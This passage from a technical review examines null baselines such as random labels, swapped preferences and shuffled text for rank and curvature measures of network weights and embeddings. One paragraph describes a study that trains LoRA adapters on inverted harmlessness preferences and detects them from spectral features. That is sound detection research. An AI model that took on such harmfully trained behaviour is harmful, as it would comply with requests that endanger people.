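To test whether alignment explains the head start, they replaced the trained first-layer filters of a small network with new ones drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance. The new filters gave the same head start, within measurement error. They then built filters without using random labels, directly from the principal directions of the images and, for deeper layers, of the previous layer's outputs. After 100 training steps on real labels, test accuracy was 31% with ordinary initial weights and 40% with three layers built from principal directions. After 1,000 steps, it was 53% and 56%. The built layers worked about as well as three layers copied from a network trained on random labels.

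Pre-training on random labels can also do harm. With a different initial scale and number of random classes, VGG16 learned the new images more slowly than it did when trained from scratch. Many neurons in its later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding when the task changed. Widening the layers reduced this problem. Even where pre-training sped up learning, the final test accuracy on real labels was lower.

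A network trained on random labels still learns a good deal about how its inputs vary. This makes it a suitable null for claims about what a network learned from the real labels, but too strict for a claim that a network picked up the statistics of natural images, since the random-label network learns those too.

### One digit classifier, four measures

Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained the same network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with real labels and with random ones. Both versions exceeded 99% accuracy on their training data. On new digits they scored 98.3% and 9.9%. These are the results for the first layer, a matrix of 784 × 512 weights:

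| Measure | Untrained | Real labels | Random labels | Floor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues above the noise edge | 0% | 6.4% | 76% | about 1,190% |
| Gap from the best-fitting Marchenko–Pastur curve | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 | about 350% |
| Effective rank as a fraction of 512 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 | about 227% |
| Tail index | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | about 68% |

By three of the four measures, training on random labels moved the layer further from noise than training on real labels did. Someone who treated distance from noise as a sign of learning would have concluded that the network trained on random labels, which had 9.9% accuracy, had learned more.

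Loftus attributes the pattern to how many directions each task requires. Sorting digits into ten classes takes a few strong directions, and with real labels 33 of the 512 eigenvalues rose above the noise edge. Each memorised image pushes the weights in a different direction, and with random labels 389 eigenvalues rose above the edge. The tail index describes the largest tenth of the eigenvalues and is lower when a few dominate, so it is the only measure here on which real labels look more extreme.

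The untrained effective rank can be used to check the baseline. Loftus computes effective rank from squared singular values, and the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that a noise matrix then has an effective rank of about e^(−q/2) times its maximum, where q is the ratio of the matrix's shorter side to its longer one. Here that factor is e^(−0.327), or 0.72, which matches the value in the table.

The share of eigenvalues above the edge is a less trustworthy measure than effective rank, because Loftus sets the edge from the variance of the weights before training, so any overall growth in the weights counts as structure. Doubling every weight would push nearly half of the eigenvalues over the edge without changing the pattern of the weights. Effective rank ignores overall scale, so its 227% is better evidence than the 1,190% for the share above the edge.

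### Deeper layers show the opposite

In a convolutional network that Loftus trained on CIFAR-10, random labels had much less effect than real ones on one large layer near the output. The normalized effective rank of this 8,192 × 256 layer fell from 0.985 to 0.691 with real labels, but only from 0.984 to 0.933 with random labels, a floor share of about 17%. But in the network's deepest convolutional layer, 84% of the eigenvalues were above the noise edge with random labels, compared with only 49% with real labels.

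Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, also found that real labels lower the rank more. They trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate, and it reached zero training error with both kinds of labels. Its inner layers ended with a much higher effective rank when the labels were random. They also checked whether the strongest output directions of one layer matched the strongest input directions of the next. A match developed and lasted with real labels, but it appeared early and then vanished with random ones.

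In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) extended the experiment to VGG16 and a speech recogniser. The differences were in the same direction, but they were weaker in VGG16, and the speech recogniser never memorised all its random labels. Both works plot these results from three runs per setting but don't give the numbers needed to calculate a floor share.

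The disagreement with the digit classifier probably comes mostly from the choice of layer. Each training step changes a weight matrix by a sum of products of an error vector and an input vector, so the layer's strongest input directions tend to receive the largest changes. The first layer's inputs are the images, which are the same under both labellings. Random labels take longer to fit, so training on them pushes the weights for longer along the few directions in which digit images vary most.

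An inner layer's inputs are the previous layer's activations, which do depend on the labels. With real labels, these activations can form a small number of groups, which concentrates the updates in a few directions. With random labels, the activations must remain distinct for individual images, so the updates spread out. None of these studies tests this account directly, and it doesn't obviously explain the convolutional layers, where the inputs are also activations.

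The measures differ as well. Yunis and colleagues compute effective rank from unsquared singular values, which give less weight to the strongest directions than Loftus's squared ones, so the two measures could rank the same two matrices differently. Yunis and colleagues also report the entropy without taking its exponential, which can't change the ranking. Different measures can't be the whole explanation, because Loftus used a single formula and still found opposite effects in two layers from different networks. The optimizer is an unlikely explanation, because both image experiments used SGD with no stated weight decay in the networks at issue.

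### A low floor in grokking

The lowest null baseline comes from *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), in which Mehendale and Chopra trained networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers modulo 97. In 15 networks that learned the true sums, the effective rank of the first layer fell by 10.5%, from a peak of 116.1 to 104.0. In five networks trained on randomly permuted answers, it fell by 1.1%, from 115.0 to 113.7.

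The floor share is about 11% (1.3/12.1) if each group's fall is measured from its peak, and about 8% (0.9/10.6) if it is measured from the initial value of 114.6.

This is also a first layer, but its floor is much lower than the floor for digits. One likely reason is the difference in inputs. The network receives each number as a list of 97 entries, with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. All the numbers are about equally common, so the inputs vary almost equally in nearly every direction. The result of Maennel and colleagues suggests that random-label training makes the weights match how the data vary, so these inputs should give the weights almost no structure. In digit images, most of the variation lies in a few directions, and the pixels near the border are nearly always blank.

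But the comparison isn't quite fair. The random-label networks reached 90% training accuracy early on and then slipped to 84%, while the other networks reached 100%. Networks that had fully memorised their random labels might have shown a larger fall.

Most of the fall in the successful networks also has little to do with learning to add. About 99% of it came after they had passed 95% test accuracy, and its size depends on a technical constant in the optimizer. When Adam rescales each step, it adds a tiny number ε to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are small enough, ε largely sets the size of the steps. Mehendale and Chopra continued three of the networks from step 20,000, where the effective rank was 115.1, with different values of ε:

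| ε | Effective rank at step 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 117.8 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 114.8 |
| 10⁻⁸ (original setting) | 104.8 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 94.7 |

Test accuracy was 100% in every case, so effective rank can rise or fall for the same solution to the same task. The random-label networks may never have entered this late phase, since they still got 16% of their training examples wrong. If so, the floor share of 11% partly reflects a difference between two stages of optimization.

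Weight decay has a similar effect. When Mehendale and Chopra raised it from 0.01 to 0.1, the networks learned addition only slightly later, but their effective rank then fell by 0.5%. That is less than the 1.1% fall in the random-label networks, although those used the weaker decay.

### Counting the directions that the outputs need

Effective rank describes the weights but doesn't show which directions the network uses. Mehendale and Chopra therefore also removed the weakest directions of the first layer and counted how many they had to keep. The accuracy-based count, which required 99% of the original test accuracy, fell from about 110 to 65 of 128 directions soon after the networks generalised, as if the solution had become simpler.

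A stricter count, which requires the outputs themselves to stay within 10%, hardly changed, from 122.4 shortly before the networks generalised to 122.3 at step 20,000. The margin between the right answer and the best wrong one grew more than fourfold. With a wider margin, a cruder approximation can still give the right answer, so the accuracy-based count fell even though the outputs depended on about the same number of directions.

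The stricter count was 116.4 in untrained networks, 123.0 in random-label networks and 127.3 in successful networks at the end of training. The floor share is therefore about 61%, compared with 11% for effective rank in the same layer of the same networks.

Random labels also undermine a proposed early sign of grokking. As these networks learn to add, each hidden neuron's weights come to resemble a single wave over the 97 numbers. Mehendale and Chopra recorded when this resemblance rose clearly above its early level. The rise came before the networks generalised, but it also occurred in all five networks trained on random labels.

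### Memorising the true labels

A network can also memorise the correct labels without ever generalising. Such a network provides a null baseline that random labels can't, because it has the same training data as a network that generalises and only the outcome differs. Seven of Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformers did this. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank of one feed-forward matrix fell by 15–23% in those seven, compared with an average of 60% in the 29 that grokked.

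Six of those seven used weaker weight decay, which affects rank on its own. The seventh had the same weight decay as the runs that grokked, and its effective rank fell by 15%, a quarter as much as theirs. Xu's grokking experiments lacked such a control, but this one is only a single run.

Memorisation's share of the fall in effective rank depends heavily on where the measurement starts. During the first 4,000 steps, weight decay shrank what remained of the random initial weights to 2% of their original size. That alone reduced the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network later grokked. Measured from initialisation, the networks that grokked lost about 76% of their effective rank and the matched run lost about 49%. Memorisation therefore covers about 64% of the fall, compared with 25% when measured from step 4,000.

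A comparison at equal training steps avoids this problem. At step 15,000, transformers that had already grokked needed about 22 directions to capture 99% of the matrix's energy. Those that would grok later needed 67, and the run that never grokked needed 81. At step 5,000, before any had grokked, the numbers were 74 and 75. This is good evidence that the low rank comes with generalising, and that memorising for the same time under the same weight decay isn't enough to produce it.

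*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) provides a random-label value for activations instead of weights. A transformer's attention heads determine how much each input position contributes to the result. Some heads spread their attention widely, and others focus on one position. Verma measured how much the heads differ in this respect (the standard deviation of their attention entropy) and took the highest value reached during training. The measure badly needs a null baseline because the maximum of a fluctuating series is above zero even if nothing systematic happens.

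In 15 random-label runs, the peak averaged 0.087, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Addition runs with very small heads peaked 1.11 standard deviations higher (p = 0.009). Verma calls this difference small, though it is large on the paper's own scale of effect sizes. Both descriptions make sense, because the difference is consistent but small relative to the peak. If the two groups varied about equally, the addition runs averaged around 0.115, and random labels alone reached roughly three quarters of that. Calculating a proper floor share would require a value for untrained networks.

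### A floor of 100% at the output

At a classifier's output layer, training on random labels can produce the same rank as training on real ones. Suppose a network has ten classes and reproduces its training targets exactly, with a 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. It then produces only ten distinct output vectors on the training data, so the output matrix has rank ten, or nine after centring, whatever the labels are.

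The activations just before the output often behave similarly. Late in training, those of each class shrink towards a single point and the ten points spread out symmetrically, which is called *neural collapse*. Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, found that this also happens with random labels if the network is large enough. A low-rank final layer therefore shows only that a network has fitted its training labels, which may be random.

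### What to hold equal

Random labels are harder to learn than real ones, so no random-label run can match a real run in every respect. Mehendale and Chopra trained networks on real and random labels for 100,000 steps each, and the random-label networks ended with much lower training accuracy. Yunis and colleagues avoided this gap in their four-layer network by training until both versions made no errors on the training data. But equal accuracy doesn't imply equal loss, since one network may assign much higher probability to its answers than the other.

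Loftus compared the digit classifiers at equal training loss. The spectra with real and random labels differed at every level of loss, so the difference isn't just due to one network fitting its data better. But the comparison didn't match the number of training steps. A network with random labels usually needs more steps to reach the same loss, and its weights may have moved further as a result. Comparing the networks at equal distance from their initial weights would help separate the effect of the labels from that of movement.

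Floor shares range from about 8% to 1,190%, so researchers can't borrow a typical value from the literature. Even an average would be meaningless, because some shares describe a fall in rank that random labels barely produce, and others describe a departure from noise that random labels exaggerate. The control has to use the same layer, measure, optimizer settings and inputs as the claim. The share is also worth reporting at more than one stage of training, since nearly all of the fall in rank in the addition networks came after they had learned the task.

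The same caution applies to measures that distinguish real from random labels well. Loftus trained digit classifiers with 21 proportions of random labels, and the tail index of the second layer explained 98% of the variance in test accuracy in held-out cases. Loftus then kept the labels clean and varied the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay over 180 settings. The tail index now explained only 17% of the variance, less than the 22% explained by the overall size of the weights. Part of the reason is that all these networks had accuracies between 91% and 99%, which left little variation to predict. Still, a low tail index in a single published network is weak evidence about what it learned unless there is a random-label network with the same settings to compare it with.

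## Does the rank of a fine-tuning update show what the model was taught?

The rank of a fine-tuning update is a poor guide to what the model learned. In Altaf's preference-training runs, real labels and half-swapped labels produced updates with nearly the same stable rank. The updates moved the weights in different directions, but rank measures ignore direction.

Much of the interest in these ranks comes from the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it a style of answering. If so, later training might make only a small, low-rank change to the weights.

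### Nearly full-rank and highly concentrated

Altaf fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, with about 500 and 360 million parameters. Each model had four training runs with the same optimizer settings and the same number of tokens (word pieces):

- 10,000 instructions with answers
- Wikipedia articles
- Python code
- the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each article in random order

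Altaf then ran direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the instruction-tuned Qwen model. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A control run used the same 10,000 pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of them, so there was no overall preference to learn.

These are the results for Qwen, as fractions of the maximum possible rank. The noise row is the difference between two random initialisations of the model.

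| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Code update | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Shuffled-words update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
| DPO update, real labels | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
| DPO update, half swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.304 | 0.055 |
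| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.537 | 0.178 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.754 | 0.436 |

The instruction update's rank is 2% below that of noise by threshold count, 12% by effective rank, 49% by participation ratio and 78% by stable rank. The update's strongest direction holds 4.2% of its energy, against 0.6% for noise, but most of the energy is spread across a long tail of weak directions. Altaf began with the threshold count alone, which made fine-tuning seem almost like noise. That count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff, and raising the cutoff from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value widens the gap from 2% to 18%.

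### What the training data changes

On Qwen, training on instructions, Wikipedia and code gave stable ranks within 0.004 of each other. On SmolLM2 the stable ranks differed more, at 0.034 for code, 0.025 for instructions and 0.020 for Wikipedia. Repeating these runs with new seeds and new samples changed the values by at most 0.0003, so the differences are real. But the value for instruction tuning falls between those for two kinds of ordinary text, so it can't be used to identify instruction tuning.

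The code runs took fewer than half as many optimizer steps as the others because code files are long. When Altaf matched steps instead of tokens, the stable rank for code on SmolLM2 rose to 0.042, further from the instruction run's value.

The floor share for the SmolLM2 instruction update is 102% with Wikipedia as the null and 97% with code. The two shares are nearly identical even though code's stable rank is 1.7 times Wikipedia's. Because noise is so far away, at 0.354, a floor share near 100% can hide a sizeable effect of the data.

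The shuffled articles produced the most concentrated update, with a stable rank of 0.042 on Qwen and 0.009 on SmolLM2, where a single direction held 21% of the energy. Shuffled text teaches little beyond word frequencies, so a very low stable rank does not indicate a more purposeful update. Similarly, in Loftus's digit classifier, random labels moved the first layer further from noise than real labels did.

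Altaf doesn't know why this happens. One idea was that the update mainly pushes the output towards common words. In the later layers, the update's strongest directions lined up with word frequency, but so did those of the instruction and code updates.

The training method can also change the spectrum when the data stay the same. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on the same web text with six methods. GaLore produced spectra similar to those of ordinary training, but CoLA, which builds the layers from low-rank pieces, did not.

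The general pattern holds in larger models. Across thirteen pairs of released checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters, Altaf found threshold counts of 91–99% and stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. Instruction-tuned releases didn't stand out here either. Qwen's instruct update was less concentrated than its coding update at 0.5 billion parameters (0.280 against 0.194), but far more concentrated at 1.5 billion (0.051 against 0.191). These releases differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of content.

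### Real and swapped preferences

On about 190 new pairs, the model trained on real labels preferred the chosen answer 65% of the time, and the control 51%. One had learned something about the preferences and the other hadn't. The floor share for stable rank is

(0.055 − 0.436) / (0.053 − 0.436) ≈ 0.99

The other three measures in the table give 97–99%. Almost all of the concentration therefore appears without any preference to learn.

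The preference signal was weak, though. The average training loss with real labels was 0.69, about where DPO starts (ln 2). Stronger preference training might have a clearer effect on the rank, but a repeat with another seed, which reached 74% on new pairs, showed no sign of this, with a stable rank of 0.054. Only one run used swapped labels, on one model, and it shared the unswapped half of its labels with the real run.

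The result bears on a suggestion by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*. They studied LoRA updates, which are low-rank additions to a frozen model, and found a few strong directions (the "head") and a tail of weaker ones. In their reference run, the effective rank settled at about 42 out of a possible 64. Random LoRA factors would give roughly 60 to 63, so chance does not explain the head.

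Zhang and colleagues suggest that this structure may depend on coherent preferences. When they gave every prompt another prompt's pair of answers, the model's performance fell sharply, but they didn't track the spectrum. Altaf's swapped run had the same kind of head without any overall preference. That counts against the suggestion, although Altaf trained all the weights and corrupted the labels in a different way.

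Their evidence that the head matters for behaviour doesn't depend on this. Loading only the top 16 directions into the base model reproduced most of the visible change in its answers, while the remaining 48 did little on their own.

### Direction separates the runs

To compare directions, Altaf treated each matrix's update as one long list of numbers and took the cosine between two such lists. The cosine is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

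| Pair of DPO runs | Signed cosine | Training pairs in common |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels, two seeds | 0.084 | 16% |
| Real labels and half swapped | 0.040 | 100% |
| Real labels (second seed) and half swapped | 0.001 | 16% |

These cosines are small, but two random 896 × 896 matrices, a common shape in this model, typically have a cosine of only about 0.001 in magnitude. The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, which have equal overlap in training data. The second real run agreed with the first and was unrelated to the swapped one.

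A comparison of updates needs to account for their sign. Altaf also measured how far the top 16 singular directions of two updates overlap, and the real run overlapped almost as much with the swapped run (0.27) as with its own repeat (0.28). Swapping a pair reverses the direction in which it changes the weights, and this overlap can't distinguish an update from its exact opposite because both have the same singular directions.

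It is still uncertain how much of the 0.084 comes from learning preferences. The shared pairs push the two real runs the same way, but half of them push the swapped run the opposite way, so they could raise the cosine between the real runs and cancel out in the cosine with the swapped run.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) also found that direction is more informative than shape. Paul trained one group of adapters on inverted harmlessness preferences and another on inverted helpfulness preferences. A classifier using spectral features separated the two groups perfectly, and it weighted direction features ten times as heavily, on average, as shape features such as stable rank. In a pilot, adapters behaved most differently from harmless ones after 600 steps of harmful training, yet their average stable and effective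 ranks were within 4% of the harmless adapters' averages.

Shape alone separated the two objectives in another pilot with six adapters. But the test sets in the main study had only two to five adapters per class. Each group also used a different slice of the preference data, so the classifier may have distinguished the prompts rather than the objectives. A swapped-label control on each slice would test that.

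### Is post-training superficial?

*Post-training* is all the training that turns a pretrained base model into an assistant, including instruction tuning and preference training. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the effective rank of the full weights W, not of the update, before and after post-training, and found that it hardly changed. One attention matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 both times.

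One argument is that if the number of effective dimensions stays the same, post-training must largely preserve the subspaces that pretraining created and recombine their contents. Knowledge from pretraining would then survive, and post-training would be superficial.

The conclusion may be right, and Wu and colleagues present the measurement as extra support for a view that has other evidence. For example, post-trained models tend to beat base models on a single attempt at a problem but often lose to them over many attempts, as one would expect if post-training narrows existing abilities. Altaf also replicated the measurement on two of Wu and colleagues' models, finding changes of 0.13% and 0.06%.

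The inference from rank to subspaces is the weak step in the argument. Effective rank depends only on the singular values, so randomly rotating a matrix's singular vectors would destroy whatever it computes without changing its effective rank.

Altaf showed that this matters in practice by adding random updates to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, each the same size as the real post-training update. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

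| Model | Change in effective rank of W | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 59.5% |
| Base + Gaussian update (two draws) | 0.50% | 4.1% and 4.8% |
| Base + real singular values in random directions | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Base + real update (the released assistant) | 0.13% | 64.5% |

The third row is the most informative because its update has exactly the same singular values as the real one. The two therefore match on every rank measure, yet the real update produces an assistant and the other ruins the model. No statistic based only on the update's singular values could distinguish them.

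Some of the damaged models' answers ran past the length limit, but even among the finished ones, only 7–8% were correct, compared with 63% for the base model. Altaf ran this test on one small model and one benchmark.

In all seven pairs of base and instruct models, the real update changed the effective rank of W less than a random one did, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.8. Post-training therefore does not just move the weights at random. The comparison does not show whether the smaller change has anything to do with alignment. The natural control for that would be fine-tuning on plain text with an update of the same size.

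He and Cao (2025) found in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* that post-training multiplies nearly all the main singular values by one common factor and rotates the singular vectors, which they take to explain why post-training relies on pretraining. As a baseline, they compared two models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and found no common factor. This baseline is too lenient because small updates of any kind leave the large singular values nearly unchanged. By Altaf's measurement, the two models differ by 156% of the size of the weights, while the seven instruct updates were only 1–13%.

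The same problem affects a result that Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) report in *GRRR*. Across 12 series of post-trained models, the cosine between the singular values before and after each stage was above 0.9999. An update of relative size ε can't lower this cosine below √(1 − ε²), so a 1% update keeps it at or above 0.99995 whatever the update does to the model.

In a more informative follow-up experiment, Qi and colleagues removed the part of each update that rescales existing singular directions and kept the part that mixes them or adds new ones. Scores on maths benchmarks stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's in 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had helped. The exception, a small model trained to imitate a much larger one, lost 20.3 points. In most cases, then, the singular values of W barely reflect the useful changes, so a stable effective rank is compatible with either a shallow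 or a deep change.

Behavioural tests are better suited to the question, but their results so far are mixed. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that improvements in style level off after about 100 examples, while task performance keeps rising with more data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), however, found that post-training greatly reduces how complex an adaptation must be to reach strong performance. This is consistent with the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach, although the models' post-training data included the benchmarks' training sets.

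### An edit based on effective rank

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Their method, Timber, keeps the strongest singular directions of the update, as many as the update's effective rank, and multiplies the rest by a factor λ below 1. They reported that average scores rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points on each of the seven models they tried.

The edit is tiny because an update's effective rank is close to that of noise, which makes the cutoff very high. On Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf found that the edit leaves 98.9% of the update's energy unchanged. Yet Wu and colleagues reported that the same model's score rose from 23.74% to 28.79% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

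The improvement is about ten questions, and it came with λ = 0.8, the mildest setting, which changes the update by only about 2% of its size. Removing the same tail completely gave 23.40%, slightly worse than no edit. A real benefit from weakening the tail would probably not appear at the mildest setting and disappear with full removal, so the improvement is more likely due to chance.

In Altaf's tests, none of the three settings changed GPQA-Diamond accuracy by as much as a point. The margins of error were about three points, so these results rule out a five-point gain under those settings but not a gain of one or two points. On the full GSM8K test set, accuracy was 62.3% both without the edit and with the recommended λ of 0.2. Shrinking the whole update to about 75% of its size, with no spectral cutoff, raised it to 65.8%.

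Uniform shrinking doesn't reliably improve performance either. In Altaf's test, it lowered GPQA-Diamond accuracy by about three points, though the interval just included zero. Wu and colleagues found that shrinking a Llama model's update to 80% reduced its average score from 27.6 to 26.0. They also reported gains for Timber over many attempts in Qwen's "thinking" mode, which Altaf didn't test.

The order of an update's singular directions can still be useful for other purposes. *Shortcuts in the Tail* kept only the strongest directions of updates to three instruction-tuned models. This reduced the models' reliance on misleading cues by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Controls that kept the weakest directions or a random selection ruled out the possibility that any low-rank approximation would have the same effect.

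### Rounding and mismatched checkpoints

An apparent update can also come from how a computer stores the weights. Developers usually release models in bf16, a format with only 8 significant bits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 disappears in rounding. With Altaf's learning rate, a typical Adam step is about 0.00002. If the weights are kept in bf16 during training, a weight of this size may never change, however many steps there are.

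This happened in Altaf's first runs, where 77–98% of the weights never changed and the measured update was an artefact. The reported runs stored the weights in a more precise format, and at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

Some released models have the same problem. The developers of OLMo 2 1B published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The preference-training stage changed the weights by only 0.4% of their size and left 39% of the entries unchanged. The reinforcement-learning stage that followed left 52% unchanged. Altaf simulated the rounding error and found that only 13% of the directions in the preference-training update, and 3% in the reinforcement-learning update, were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

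Both updates nevertheless had threshold counts above 90%. Rounding adds many weak directions, which inflates any measure that counts them. Stable rank is much less sensitive to this, but its very low values for these two stages (0.012 and 0.013) reflect a few real directions on top of rounding error. Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from these values.

A rank measure also can't show that someone has subtracted the wrong model. OLMo's instruction-tuned checkpoint can't have started from the main version of the released base model, the obvious choice, because the cosine between their weights is 0.00. Yet their difference has a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real update and far below the 0.336 of noise. Altaf found the likely parent among the model's mid-training checkpoints, where the cosine was 0.995.

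## What does shuffled text reveal about the shape of an embedding space?

Shuffling the training text shows which features of a word embedding depend on which words occur together, and which arise from word frequencies and the training method alone. In Quigley's experiments, the low local dimension of word embeddings mostly disappeared after shuffling. But in one model, 91% of the apparent excess curvature remained.

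A word embedding gives each word a vector, so a vocabulary forms a cloud of points. The cloud's singular values describe how far it extends in each direction, but not how the points are arranged inside it. Claims about dimension, curvature or tree-like structure concern that arrangement, so they need separate null baselines.

### Surrogate data

The method comes from the study of irregular signals. A low estimated dimension can suggest that a simple chaotic system produced a signal, but correlated noise can also give a low estimate. In *Testing for Nonlinearity in Time Series*, Theiler and colleagues (1992) therefore compared real signals with a null baseline called *surrogate data*, which is artificial data with the same linear correlations.

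Neuroscientists face the same problem. In *Structure in Neural Population Recordings*, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) asked whether patterns across many neurons are a by-product of simpler features. Their surrogate recordings keep the correlations across times, neurons and experimental conditions.

Quigley adapted the idea to released versions of GloVe and Word2Vec, both with 300 dimensions. The main tests use 2,000 words from each, drawn evenly across the frequency range of the 100,000 most common. Each vector is scaled to length 1, since people usually compare word vectors by angle. There are four nulls:

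1. **Isotropic.** Draw Gaussian vectors with equal variance in every direction. This keeps only the number of points and dimensions.
2. **Covariance-matched.** Compute the embedding's mean μ and covariance Σ, find a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, and draw z = μ + Lε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. This also keeps the directions in which the cloud is stretched.
3. **Marginal-permuted.** Shuffle each coordinate across words independently, as in parallel analysis. This keeps only the separate coordinate distributions.
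4. **Shuffled corpus.** Put the words of the training text in random order and train a new embedding with the same settings. This keeps word frequencies and the training method, but destroys the contexts.

Draws from the first three nulls are scaled to length 1 as well. Beating the isotropic null is weak evidence, because almost any real data set does. The second and third are more informative together:

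| Differs from covariance-matched null | Differs from marginal-permuted null | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The covariance is enough to explain the value |
| Yes | No | The separate coordinate distributions are enough |
| Yes | Yes | Neither is enough alone, though a combination might be |
| No | No | Either one is enough |

For example, Quigley linked each word to its 15 nearest neighbours and counted how many links the best-connected word had. In Word2Vec that word had 113 links, which is 8.5 standard deviations above the marginal-permuted null but only 2.6 above the covariance-matched one. The second figure is below the conventional threshold of three, so by that standard the covariance is enough to explain the count.

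The fourth null tests where any remaining structure came from. Quigley's variant of the floor share takes how far models trained on shuffled text depart from their covariance-matched null and divides it by how far the original model departs from its own. A share near 1 means that frequencies and the training method are enough to produce the structure, and a share near 0 means that the structure depends on context.

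### Measures that the covariance fixes

A covariance-matched null has the same participation ratio as the original embedding by design. It also has the same *PCA dimension* (the number of principal components needed to hold, say, 95% of the variance), so neither measure can detect structure beyond the covariance.

Small gaps do appear in finite samples, and they can look significant. GloVe's PCA dimension was 224, while the null's was 216 in all ten draws. The null's standard deviation was zero, so the gap could not be expressed in standard deviations.

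Sampling probably explains most of these gaps. The null draws 2,000 points from a covariance that was itself estimated from only 2,000 words, and this second round of sampling makes the eigenvalues more uneven. For a skip-gram model with a participation ratio of 127 before scaling, the sample-size formula of Chun and colleagues predicts 1/(1/127 + 1/2,000), or about 119, for the null, and Quigley's null averaged 119. Scaling the vectors adds to the mismatch by slightly changing the covariance of each draw.

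### Local dimension

The *intrinsic dimension* of a cloud is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within it. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though it takes up space in three dimensions.

Quigley's main measure, the Levina–Bickel estimator, infers this number from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ. The tenth-nearest neighbour is therefore at about 71% of the distance of the twentieth if d = 2, and at about 98% if d = 30. The estimate at one point is

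d̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(r_k / r_j) ]⁻¹

where r_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1, and k is 20. The final figure is the average over all points.

Retraining the released embeddings would require their original training text. Quigley instead trained skip-gram and GloVe on 500 million words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia, and then on three shuffled copies.

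| Embedding | Estimated dimension | Covariance-matched null |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, released | 25.9 | 60.6 |
| Word2Vec, released | 27.2 | 71.3 |
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 27.2 | 61.0 |
| Skip-gram, shuffled Wikipedia | 71.1 | 75.6 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 32.1 | 53.7 |
| GloVe, shuffled Wikipedia | 42.2 | 38.2 |

Every embedding trained on intact text scores far below its null. After shuffling, 13% of the deficit remains for skip-gram and none remains for GloVe, whose shuffled models score slightly above their null. The deficit therefore depends mostly on which words occur together.

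The deficit doesn't come from a few dense clusters either. The tightest clusters in the released embeddings were mostly lists from recurring formats, such as sports rosters and news datelines. Removing them changed the estimated dimension by at most 0.6.

The null clouds for the released embeddings extend through all 300 dimensions but score only 61 to 71, because 2,000 points are too few to show how such a large space is filled. A score of 26 therefore doesn't mean that the words occupy 26 dimensions. Other claims that rely on the absolute score have the same problem. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports peak dimensions of about 19–22 in six language models and describes this as 1–3% of the available width. A cloud that used the full width would also score far below that width, so the percentage doesn't measure how much of the space a model uses.

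The choice of estimator also changes the answer. These are the shares that remained after shuffling:

| Measure | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Local dimension (Levina–Bickel) | 13% | −19% |
| Local dimension (distances along a neighbour graph) | 9% | −15% |
| Correlation dimension | 129% | 119% |
| Volume growth | 88% | 87% |
| Ollivier–Ricci curvature | 91% | −87% |

Correlation dimension and volume growth also count how many points lie within a given distance, but they use much larger distances. On these measures, shuffled text produces nearly as large a deficit as real text, or a larger one. The claim that meaning makes word embeddings low-dimensional is therefore defensible for small neighbourhoods, but not for the cloud as a whole.

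### Curvature and tree-likeness

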